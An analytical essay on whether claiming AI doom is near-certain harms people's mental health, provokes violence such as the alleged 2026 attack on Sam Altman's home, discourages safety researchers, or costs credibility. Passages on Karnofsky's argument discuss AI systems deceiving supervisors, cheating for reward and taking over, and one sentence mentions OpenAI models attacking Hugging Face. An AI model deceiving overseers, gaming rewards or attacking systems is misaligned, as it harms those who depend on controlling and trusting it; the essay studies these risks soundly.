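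Near-certainty may even be a comfort. Ruby points out that people often prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, and that someone who has stopped hoping suffers less from each new piece of bad news. Ruby felt this pull but tried to resist it, allowing perhaps a 3% or 5% chance that things go well through luck. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 40% may find it harder to stay calm than a pessimist who has already grieved.

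Near-certainty takes away a common consolation, which is that people already live with other risks of death. Scammell and DivineMango summarise an essay by Justis about how a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse should feel. That is about twice the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and far below the 14% chance of dying of cancer, and people have children and make plans despite both. Scammell and DivineMango note that this argument works only if the chance of doom in the near term is fairly small, perhaps below 40%. It therefore can't reassure someone who believes Yudkowsky's figure.

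A fair test would give similar people the same facts about AI, tell only some of them that death is almost certain, and measure everyone's anxiety and depression over the following months. The difference between the groups would be the effect of the claim itself. The personal accounts can't isolate that effect because each person had heard the claim, the arguments and the news together.

### Relief, resolve and choosing an attitude

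Some readers felt better after reading the 2022 post. One liked being told that they did not have to believe a plan would work before working on it, and compared this to "noticing your feet on the ground". Another decided to try to solve alignment because the post had convinced them that the experts had no plan. A third had read Yudkowsky at 21 and gone through what they called an "existential hell". By 24 they were calmer and working on AI safety, but they would have counted as an example of despair if someone had asked them earlier.

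Scammell and DivineMango write that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. Their list includes advice to grieve, play, work at a sustainable pace and treat the size of the problem as an exciting challenge. Much of this advice works however likely doom is. Duncan Sabien, for example, suggests that people judge themselves by whether they did their best with what they had. A writer called TurnTrout says a sad future doesn't oblige anyone to be sad now, since people can look at the situation and then do whatever makes them strongest and happiest.

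A member of Scientist Rebellion, a climate protest group, said that activists there had become too depressed to act, and that the group came to see this as a primary threat to its work. It set up task forces and training on burnout, and asked members which useful activities they could keep up for another decade. The member said this was working, and that people had not needed optimism to have the kind of hope that leads to action. This is one activist's report, but it suggests that a movement can keep a frightening message and still do a lot to look after its members.

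Pessimists can also reply that a claim may be both distressing and true. A cancer diagnosis causes misery, but that is no reason to doubt it. This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Chollet and LeCun, who think the forecast is wrong as well as harmful. If they are right that it is wrong, the suffering it causes is needless.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, explained how he copes himself. He said he was writing only because Raymond Arnold, another member of the community, had asked him to, and he expected his methods to work for almost nobody else. He described three of them:

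- As a writer of fiction, he finds the character who goes mad as the world ends too predictable to be worth playing.
- He does not make the end of the world a story about himself and his feelings.
- He simply decides to stay sane.

The third and strangest method uses an image that Yudkowsky says his mind holds of what he is about to do, which feels like a prediction but works as a plan. When he is lying in bed, he can replace the image of staying there with one of getting up, and a few seconds later he does. In the same way, he refuses to store any image of himself breaking down as the end comes closer. He insists that this is different from talking himself into a convenient belief. He makes an exception for illness, where he thinks medication is probably faster and more effective than clear thinking.

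If he is right that some people break down partly because they expect to, anyone who describes despair as the natural reaction may be adding to it. That would include both the Bankless host who compared the message to a terminal diagnosis and critics who warn that pessimism makes people depressed.

Arnold replied that this kind of advice had helped in the past, as a reminder that being melodramatic is a choice. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had missed the harder problem, which is that people whose sense of purpose depends on leaving something behind may not be tempted by drama but may no longer know what a sensible life would look like. The reply was that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and that they could replace it as soon as they thought of something better. This was meant as a minimum, but LeCun would see it as exactly what he was complaining about.

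### Violence and other desperate acts

The most serious fear is that a few listeners will conclude that anything is permitted, including violence. The average reaction is a poor measure of this risk. If a message reached ten million people and drove one in a million of them to carry out an attack, there would be ten attacks, even if everyone else stayed calm.

Yudkowsky argued against desperate acts at length in the 2022 post, and other people who fear extinction have rejected violence just as firmly. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by one of them, says that calls for attacks on AI companies have come from outside this group, often as a taunt that anyone who really believed in the danger would already be bombing the companies. The essay acknowledges that Yudkowsky asked governments to use force to uphold limits on AI in his 2023 TIME article. Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom,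 likewise opposes all lawless violence but accepts force as a last resort when someone flagrantly violates an established government policy.

His guest John Alioto, an AI engineer, still thought Yudkowsky's language was violent rhetoric. Most laws ultimately rest on force, so the distinction between a state enforcing a treaty and a man with a petrol bomb is an ordinary one. Alioto's worry is easier to understand if it concerns an unstable reader, who might remember the stakes but not the distinction.

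The question became less abstract in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat. Stop AI, a protest group, said that a former leader had disappeared and might be a danger to himself or others, though it knew of no specific threat. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group warned the security teams of the major AI companies. *You can't trust violence* says that its writer made similar calls and that the man had indicated possible violent intentions. These accounts of him all come from worried people in the same movement.

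The second incident was much more serious. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. It also alleges that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

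Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that court documents quote the suspect as writing about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI and that a mental health crisis caused his actions (Newsday, 2026). His parents said his mental health problems had begun only recently. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point no court had ruled on what he did or why.

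Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack while, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, much about it was still unknown. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, blames doom rhetoric directly. It says the suspect became a self-described "crusader" after reading critics of AI such as Yudkowsky, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had suggested violence against technology executives months earlier.

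His links to organised groups seem to have been slight. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups said he had never been a member. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, called such violence immoral and ineffective, adding that "nothing hurts your cause more".

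If the allegations are true, one of the attacker's stated reasons was a belief that AI threatens humanity with extinction. That is some evidence for the critics' fear, but it doesn't show whether the belief, the mental health crisis his lawyer describes, or both led to the attack. It also doesn't show that near-certainty mattered, since someone convinced that Altman was taking a 20% risk with every life on Earth could be just as angry.

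The alleged document also shows little of the helplessness LeCun described. Prosecutors say its author asked others to join his movement and told Altman to redeem himself if he survived. Someone who writes that presumably thinks the outcome can still change. Giving listeners a remedy may therefore protect them from despair without preventing violence, because someone who believes AI can be stopped still has to be persuaded that violence is the wrong way to stop it.

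## Whether it drives off researchers and discourages useful work

Claims that AI doom is nearly certain could also do harm by changing what people work on, even if the claims distress no one. People already in AI safety may lose the motivation to keep trying, people considering the field may choose another career, and everyone may neglect modest work that would help if the problem is easier than the pessimists think. These effects could occur separately. For instance, a message might recruit hundreds of people but steer most of them away from the work most likely to matter.

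### Researchers already in the field

The most direct evidence of lost motivation is second-hand. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish passed on a remark that Yudkowsky's criticism was sapping a leading researcher's motivation. Ladish was "pretty sure" the effect was real but did not know how large it was. He thought Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in other people's plans and should keep doing it, but he worried that constantly hearing about flaws doesn't make anyone want to come up with the next plan.

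A commenter on the 2022 "death with dignity" post said that any idea good enough to satisfy an imaginary Yudkowsky on their shoulder would make them work even harder, but that they had no such idea, so "I only cultivate my garden". Someone who tests ideas this way may discard them before anyone else has seen them. That saves time if the ideas are bad. But new research ideas usually have flaws at first, and the imaginary critic may be harsher than the real Yudkowsky.

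Another commenter doubted that the post had demotivated anybody, since people usually find it easier to work for something they can control, such as their own dignity, than for something they can't, such as the survival of the world. Others disagreed. One had heard from three people who each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post. Another did not accept Yudkowsky's odds, but wrote that anyone who did might reasonably stop doing alignment research, and that they might have done so themselves.

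These harms are small or hypothetical. A lost day matters little, and Ladish did not say the researcher he spoke to had stopped working. The last comment is the most worrying because it implies that the loss would grow if more researchers believed the forecast, and most don't.

Researchers also complained that the pessimists dismissed their work without suggesting anything better. One critic pointed out that Yudkowsky expected nearly every approach to fail, including MIRI's own, and asked what lesson others should draw, since it could hardly be that they should all give up or join MIRI. In reply, someone from MIRI quoted a discussion from the previous November, in which a participant had asked Yudkowsky what he would have researchers work on if he could decide for them. The first answer that came to mind was "I don't know". When a newcomer asked under the 2022 post for advice on entering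 the field so late, Yudkowsky had none to give and said it was no longer clear to him what made a difference.

He could not honestly have given more encouraging answers. MIRI has since begun calling for an international halt, so the complaint is weaker than it was in 2022. But a campaign for a treaty does little to help a technical researcher decide which experiment to run next.

### Newcomers

A final-year computer science student at MIT wrote that the 2022 post had convinced him and one of two friends not to work on AI or alignment at all. All three had been seriously considering AI, and he had been leaning towards it until then. Someone replied that many people in the field, including the largest group of those with real AI experience, thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, and that a student could reject his view without rejecting the whole subject.

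Claiming that doom is nearly certain can repel newcomers, who may believe the claim and see no point in joining the field, or disbelieve it and think less of a field that seems to take it seriously.

Other readers were drawn to the work instead, including one who took up alignment after learning that the experts had no plan. One commenter, judging from occasional conversations with new people, would not have been surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the post. According to the commenter, most of them said they hadn't realised how bad things were or had assumed MIRI was dealing with it.

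This is plausible, because people are more willing to help when they learn that nobody else is handling the problem. But the commenter was talking to people who had joined, and was unlikely to meet those who had read the post and gone into cryptography instead. Comparing the two groups would require asking a broad sample of students who had considered AI safety what they read and what they did next.

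The recruits' reasons also don't depend on near-certainty. "Nobody has a solution and few people are looking for one" is alarming even to someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%. In 2023 one optimist about alignment made nearly the same appeal. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, said that current efforts were not on track, and urged the best researchers to join because he thought the problem could be solved. If such appeals recruit as well as the pessimists' do, claiming that doom is near-certain only adds the risk of putting people off.

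In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI safety to researchers chosen at random from authors at three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 people rated each piece on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers, and rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest. The two lowest-rated pieces, an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, were among the most direct about existential risk. Common complaints were that the readings were too philosophical or speculative, offered too little empirical evidence, or dwelt on existential risk and fear.

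The study was a small pilot with several limitations. Every reader got the same suggested reading order, so earlier pieces could have affected opinions of later ones. Readers also knew who wrote each piece. They liked Steinhardt's most, at an average of 5.7 out of 7, but a talk by Gates came second at 5.4, and that gap could easily be chance. The ratings date from 2022, when AI was much less capable and warnings about it sounded more speculative than they do now.

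More importantly, none of the eight pieces said that doom was near-certain. The results suggest that this audience would have disliked such a piece, but they don't show that it would have recruited fewer people. A small field can grow by recruiting a small minority of readers, so a text that 95% of its audience dislikes but that leads 5% to change careers recruits better than one that everybody enjoys without acting on it. One commenter raised the related concern that gentler introductions might attract people to topics with little bearing on extinction.

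Researchers can change their minds when someone discusses the risks with them calmly. Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, and five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a high proportion for a single conversation, though a researcher whose beliefs change may not change careers.

### How fast the field has grown

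If near-certain doom claims drove away most potential researchers, the field should have struggled to grow after 2022. It grew quickly. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated the number of people working on AI safety, counting part-time workers as fractions of a full-time one:

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
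| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, using what the post calls an intuitive guess. The 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed, so part of the increase comes from better counting. The newer data imply growth of about 21% a year in technical work and 30% in non-technical work. Working backwards at those rates gives about 570 people in 2022, so the field would have roughly doubled rather than nearly tripled. That may understate the growth, because the newer method assumes every organisation has had its present size since it was founded, which inflates the totals for earlier years. One commenter noticed that McAleese always revised past years' totals upwards, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher.

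Published research suggests that growth continued into 2026. One project used a language model to sort papers from the same three conferences by title and abstract. It counted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count covers only two of the conferences. AI safety papers rose from 1.0% to 8.3% of all accepted papers.

So the message did not stop the field from growing, but this doesn't show that it helped. McAleese found 1,100 people in the field in 2025, and we don't know whether there would have been, say, 1,300 or only 900 without any near-certain doom claims.

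The timing of the field's growth doesn't settle the question either. Technical safety work began to grow rapidly around 2020, two years before the "death with dignity" post. Non-technical work sped up around 2023, when the pessimists were becoming much better known, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the start of government hiring could also explain that growth. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office alone account for about 125 of the people on McAleese's lists.

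Much of the research growth also came from outside the community where the pessimists are best known. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 that could be checked had one. Some of the other authors may have read Yudkowsky, but many probably took up safety because AI systems had become important and their faults easy to study.

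Even if the message did bring people in, a larger field isn't necessarily a better one. Commenters on the 2022 post recalled that people worried about AI risk had helped interest Elon Musk in the subject in 2014. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on such risks, and then helped found OpenAI, which many of them consider one of the most damaging things anyone has done in this area. They thought many other people had also gone to work on making AI more capable because the arguments about its dangers had persuaded them of its power.

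### Karnofsky's case for ordinary work

The third alleged harm is that people may stay in the field but stop doing work that looks too small to matter. The arithmetic of log odds is already one reason for a pessimist to keep doing this work, since most of the expected gain from a modest project comes from the cases in which the pessimist is wrong. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky described what such a case might look like and called it "success without dignity".

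Karnofsky thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on existential risk from AI barely grew in size or influence and made no surprising discoveries.

In the first, developers build AI systems of roughly human ability that are safe enough to use. Karnofsky thought this might turn out to be very hard or almost trivial. The difficulty depends, for example, on how often human supervisors reward a system for deceiving them, whether they check each step of its work or only the result, and whether capable systems naturally develop large ambitions of their own. Systems in early 2023 learned mostly by predicting text, with a little reinforcement learning (training by reward). He found this fairly encouraging because such systems pick up human concepts and have few opportunities to gain by cheating. Simple precautions might then be enough. Developers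 could train some AI systems to report danger signs in others, or search hard for inputs that make a system misbehave and train the misbehaviour away.

In the second stage, people use these systems to keep more dangerous ones from taking over. Large numbers of AI workers could look for an alignment method that takes few resources and still works on more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments impose strict controls. They might also repair security holes well enough for people to contain even very capable AI. If safe systems greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, that advantage might sustain itself.

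Karnofsky expected all of this to look terrible up close, with companies making foolish decisions and regulators leaving loopholes. But he thought most successful human efforts look like that, and compared them to a bed net full of holes, which can still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky contrasted his view with a common one on which humanity is doomed without a miracle, so the only things worth doing are buying time for the miracle and supporting the rare geniuses who might produce it. If he is right, a lot of ordinary work also matters, including improving computer security, writing safety standards, understanding current AI systems and keeping a good reputation with regulators. He said he disliked guessing at motives, but he suspected that the miracle view appeals to people who would rather do deep thinking than deal with public relations. He also said that his argument was no reason to relax,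 because extra effort matters most when things could go either way.

Karnofsky discussed three objections. AI might surpass human ability so quickly that no one has time to make use of the safe human-level systems. Even human-level systems might have dangerous ambitions. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few hostile systems could defeat many safe ones. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely.

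Together, the three objections are more serious than they sound. If each has a 40% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. At 20% each, it is about 51%. These figures are only illustrations, because the objections are probably related and one of them could be right without leading to disaster. The figures fit easily with Karnofsky's claim of "more than 10%", but they wouldn't support the conclusion that things will probably be fine.

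One of his grounds for hope has also weakened. As he expected, training now relies more on rewarding results. Developers use far more reinforcement learning, often on long tasks where they judge a system mainly by whether it succeeded, which gives the system more chances to earn rewards by cheating.

A commenter raised the broader doubt that people who introduce powerful technologies, such as social media, have seldom foreseen or dealt with the consequences. In Karnofsky's story, a good outcome follows if people avoid a catastrophe, but the commenter thought humanity had never really controlled its technology and would have to coordinate much better for things to go well. This is a reason to put lower odds on a good outcome, though the commenter also thought hardly anyone knew enough to be highly confident either way.

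Karnofsky's argument does not depend on success being likely. Even a 10% chance of success is a good reason to do the ordinary work, but someone who is almost sure of doom may never consider it. The field as a whole has shown little sign of this mistake so far. Technical safety research roughly doubled in the three years after the 2022 post, and much of it is the sort of practical work Karnofsky had in mind.

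### Grace on futility

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited, a habit that could make useful work look pointless. In her account, if nobody can delay AI forever, they treat a delay as no delay at all. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. If companies have a financial reason to build dangerous AI, they assume that no disincentive could outweigh it.

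Grace called this a weak guess and possibly an unfair one. She was mainly writing about slowing AI down, an idea she thought many safety researchers had dismissed too quickly. Some people told her it was futile because everyone would probably just die a few years later. She found it odd that the same people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, despite the huge technical difficulty, yet were ready to give up over a political one.

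She also gave examples of caution or neglect delaying valuable technologies for a decade or more, which suggest that the pressure to develop them is weaker than people imagine. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

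Yudkowsky remarked that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook would just destroy the world a year later. This is a good example of the reasoning that worried her. But the delay would give everyone alive another year of life, and researchers and governments more time to act.

Pessimists can reply that superintelligence is an unusual case because partial success may be worth very little. A law that prevents nine out of ten burglaries is a good law, but one that stops nine out of ten superintelligence projects may only change which project kills everyone. This reply is fair about the final outcome if the tenth project goes ahead at full speed. It is weaker if the law also makes that project slower, more expensive or easier to detect, and Grace argues that people should estimate such effects instead of assuming they are zero.

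The pessimists have since accepted Grace's main conclusion. Slowing AI became a much more popular aim around the time her essay appeared, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt. This makes it harder to accuse them of a general belief in futility, but someone who believes that only a worldwide halt can save humanity may still be tempted to dismiss smaller measures, such as a reporting law or a safety test, for the reasons Grace described.

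### When discouragement would be useful

Pessimists have a more direct answer to the charge that they discourage useful work, which is that most of the work is useless and people should stop doing it. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had attempted the real problem instead of picking easy, irrelevant ones and creating an illusion of progress. In the comments, he explained that MIRI had avoided some popular lines of research because people working on them tended to stumble about until they reached a bad solution that their standards were too loose to rule out. If he is right, a researcher discouraged from such work loses nothing and can look for something better or help stop AI development.

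Another commenter argued that some effort is likely to be wasted because the people most hopeful about a line of research tend to stay with it longest, so those who overrate it probably do a large share of the work. Some pessimism could correct this. But by the same reasoning, the loudest critics will often be people who underrate the research, which is a reason to be cautious about them too.

Useless research could also do harm. One critic of the field argued in 2023 that belief in a technical solution encourages AI companies to press ahead and leads politicians and journalists to think that clever people are taking care of safety. On this view, an alignment researcher helps a little just by quitting, because the public gets a more accurate picture.

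Without that last argument, the pessimists need to be right about more than the difficulty of the problem. Some discouraged researchers will move to campaigning for a halt, and others will leave for unrelated jobs. Suppose that a trained researcher, in the cases where ordinary research can help at all, does five times as much good by continuing as by campaigning. The share of discouraged researchers who must switch for the message to break even is then five times the chance that ordinary research can help:

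| Chance that ordinary research can help | Share who must switch to campaigning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |

Above a 20% chance, the message does harm even if all the researchers switch. The factor of five is invented, and a pessimist might put it at one or less. At one, the message would break even at a 10% chance if only a tenth of the researchers switched. But nobody knows how many do. Of the two MIT students who turned away from AI, only one described his plans. He had been weighing alignment against working on distributed systems and cryptography and giving away part of his earnings, and he did not mention campaigning.

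A pessimist can consistently favor campaigning over research, but this takes much more than believing that alignment is probably too hard. They must be confident that ordinary research would fail even in most of the cases where their own picture of AI is wrong, since those are the cases in which research would matter. They must also think that campaigning has a reasonable chance of working, though MIRI has said it considers its own policy efforts very unlikely to succeed.

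Detailed criticism avoids much of this difficulty. If Yudkowsky explains why a particular method will fail on more capable systems, the people using it can check his reasoning, then repair the method, abandon it or show that he is wrong. The long list of reasons for pessimism he published in June 2022 gave researchers far more to check than the April post. A general statement that every plan will fail gives them nothing to test and also discourages people whose plans he has never seen.

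## Whether it costs credibility with officials and the public

Most officials and voters can't check a pessimist's reasons as other researchers can, so they judge a warning partly by who gives it and how it sounds. Critics say that claims of near-certain doom lose credibility on both grounds, and that listeners then dismiss moderates' warnings as well.

Much of the evidence comes from autumn 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off weeks of public argument about extinction. Most of the people at the centre of that argument were not pessimists. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He leads alignment work at Anthropic, which builds AI, whereas MIRI wants all such companies to stop. Critics often call all of these people "doomers", which makes it hard to tell how much claiming near-certainty itself damages credibility.

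### The cult charge and the question of tone

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders who warn of extinction are sincere, but he doesn't think anyone else should believe them. He says almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around forums such as LessWrong, and jokes that "Rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood". He adds that the computer scientist Cal Newport had just described rationalism in The New York Times as essentially a cult.

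The insult contains a reasonable point about evidence. Agreement among fifty people is much weaker evidence if they share friends, employers and reading lists, and have spent years persuading one another, than if they reached their conclusion separately.

The usual reply is that many people outside this circle are worried too. Alexander cites Hinton and Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023, and the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, over half of whom put the risk at 10% or more. This answers Karpf well on whether the danger deserves attention. It helps the pessimists much less, because speakers have less independent support the higher the figure they give, and few of these outsiders are anywhere near 95%.

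Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a different reply. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much AI safety work. He told Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. This defends the movement's charity, but a group can do great good and still have members who think too much alike.

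Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complained about its manner as well as its argument. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared following the book's tangents to being locked in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms for the first time. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, found it condescending and shallow, though he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and simply wrong. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls their view "terrified (and some say terrifying)". Becker and Ball also reject the argument, so we can't tell from their reviews whether a calmer book would have persuaded them.

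Sounding calm can also hurt credibility. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, argues that safety researchers fail to persuade people because they don't sound frightened enough. He thought Hubinger had announced the possible death of everyone as if it were a fun fact. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had written a long, carefully qualified post giving a roughly 20% chance that misalignment would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg writes that most people who believed such things would be out of their minds with fear. He finds the Stop AI protesters, some of whom chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, easier to believe.

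Wennerberg's evidence is thin. The audience laughed when he asked about extinction activists at a talk by a left-wing critic of technology, but people who attend such a talk may be unusually likely to laugh. Still, his complaint raises a difficulty for the pessimists. Yudkowsky told his readers in 2022 not to run wailing through the streets, because onlookers would stop listening. If Wennerberg is right, some onlookers also stop listening when pessimists stay calm, and they should find a calm speaker who gives a 95% chance of doom stranger than one who gives 10%.

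### Overconfidence and the Pinker–Alexander exchange

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long been the best-known person to accuse people worried about AI of overconfidence. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a blog post whose writer largely agrees with him, quotes his complaint that they start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones. Each uncertain assumption makes the whole argument less likely to hold. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90% likely, the whole argument is only 59% likely. To reach 95%, each step would have to be about 99% likely.

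Pessimists can use the same arithmetic, because survival may also require several things to go right. If it requires four, each with an even chance, humanity has about a 6% chance of surviving. Either outcome will look improbable when a speaker presents it as depending on several things all happening. A 95% chance of doom will therefore sound absurd to a listener who has only thought of doom as a chain of assumptions, but it may seem natural to one who thinks of survival that way.

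Critics fear that a listener who rejects the stated probability of doom will also reject the sound parts of the warning. Pinker's argument with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, is a useful case because both men wrote at length. In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates reward clever put-downs and tempt people to seek dominance. The letter's subtitle says that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Pinker called most doomer scenarios preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

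Alexander had accused Pinker of making or promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker denied calling Alexander names and said that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. If Alexander's description is fair, part of what looks like a response to overconfidence is really a repeat of the cult accusation.

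Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, then answered Pinker's objections in order. Pinker's first objection was that doomers imagine intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience, whereas any real system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that later systems will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass humans.

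Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 they had joined a wider argument over whether larger models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one. Alexander expected them to improve, while Pinker guessed that they would keep failing. GPT-4 could do such sums, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Sceptics can also lose credibility through bad forecasts, and over the past few years those who expected AI to stall have had the worse record.

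In his long rejoinder in November, Pinker distinguished AI safety from AI doom, so he seems to have rejected the predictions of extinction without rejecting the rest of the subject. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men, points out that they agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This is mildly reassuring for moderates, although Pinker has read far more about the subject than most officials and may be better at distinguishing safety from doom.

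The exchange is weaker evidence about near-certainty than it might appear, because Alexander's own odds of extinction, as Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, are between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". A critic who finds 25% ridiculous probably won't listen any more closely to a pessimist who comes down from 95% to 60%.

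### False alarms

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compared fear of AI to fear of the Y2K bug, which people expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand and little happened, so it isn't clear how much of the fear was mistaken. Many people remember the episode as a panic, and a warning that succeeds in preventing a disaster can be remembered the same way.

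His newer example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker observed in November 2026 that the writers had named 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. They had said that their median estimates were somewhat later. According to Wennerberg, in their November update they still expected an AI as capable as an AI company's own researchers sometime in 2027. If 2027 passes quietly, few people will remember that the median estimates were later or that the scenario put the deaths in 2030.

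A listener should trust a forecaster less after a failed prediction of catastrophe, but how much less depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to a sceptic, who puts the chance of catastrophe by a certain date at 1%, and to someone more alarmed. The date then passes without a catastrophe.

| Alarmed forecaster's chance of catastrophe by the date | Weight the listener should now give that forecaster |
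|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% |

A moderate loses almost no credibility, while someone who was nearly certain loses almost all of it. But the last row applies only to a pessimist who names a date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a central claim that is conditional and undated, so a year without catastrophe is no evidence against it if nobody has built superintelligence yet. The drawback is that critics can call the claim untestable.

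Extinction forecasts also cannot earn pessimists credibility by coming true, because nobody would survive. Pessimists can gain credibility only from predictions about what happens beforehand, such as how fast AI improves or whether it starts to attack computer systems. Some events of 2026 made such warnings look better, including the July cyberattack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face.

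Officials are more likely to notice that they have heard similar warnings before. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, opens by describing AI leaders who warn of profound risks and demand a pause, then reveals that this refers to an open letter from March 2023. Developers ignored the letter and nothing terrible followed. That counts against anyone who expected an immediate disaster, but not against people who thought the danger would come with much more capable systems. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues more generally that the failure of many past predictions can't justify dismissing every new one.

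### Warnings as advertising

Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did the equivalent with a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control.

Newport then argues that if AI companies believe their products could destroy humanity, the only moral course is to stop at once and use every resource they have to stop the others. If they don't believe it, in Newport's view, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. One reader objected that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their product was dangerous and carried on for the money, so an AI company that keeps building may still believe its own warnings, though that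 would reflect badly on its character.

Pessimists who want AI stopped don't face this dilemma. MIRI has no product to sell, and it is doing roughly what Newport says an honest company would do.

Other critics of the companies suspect different motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that the chief executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. Serazio makes the more modest claim that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product, since an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

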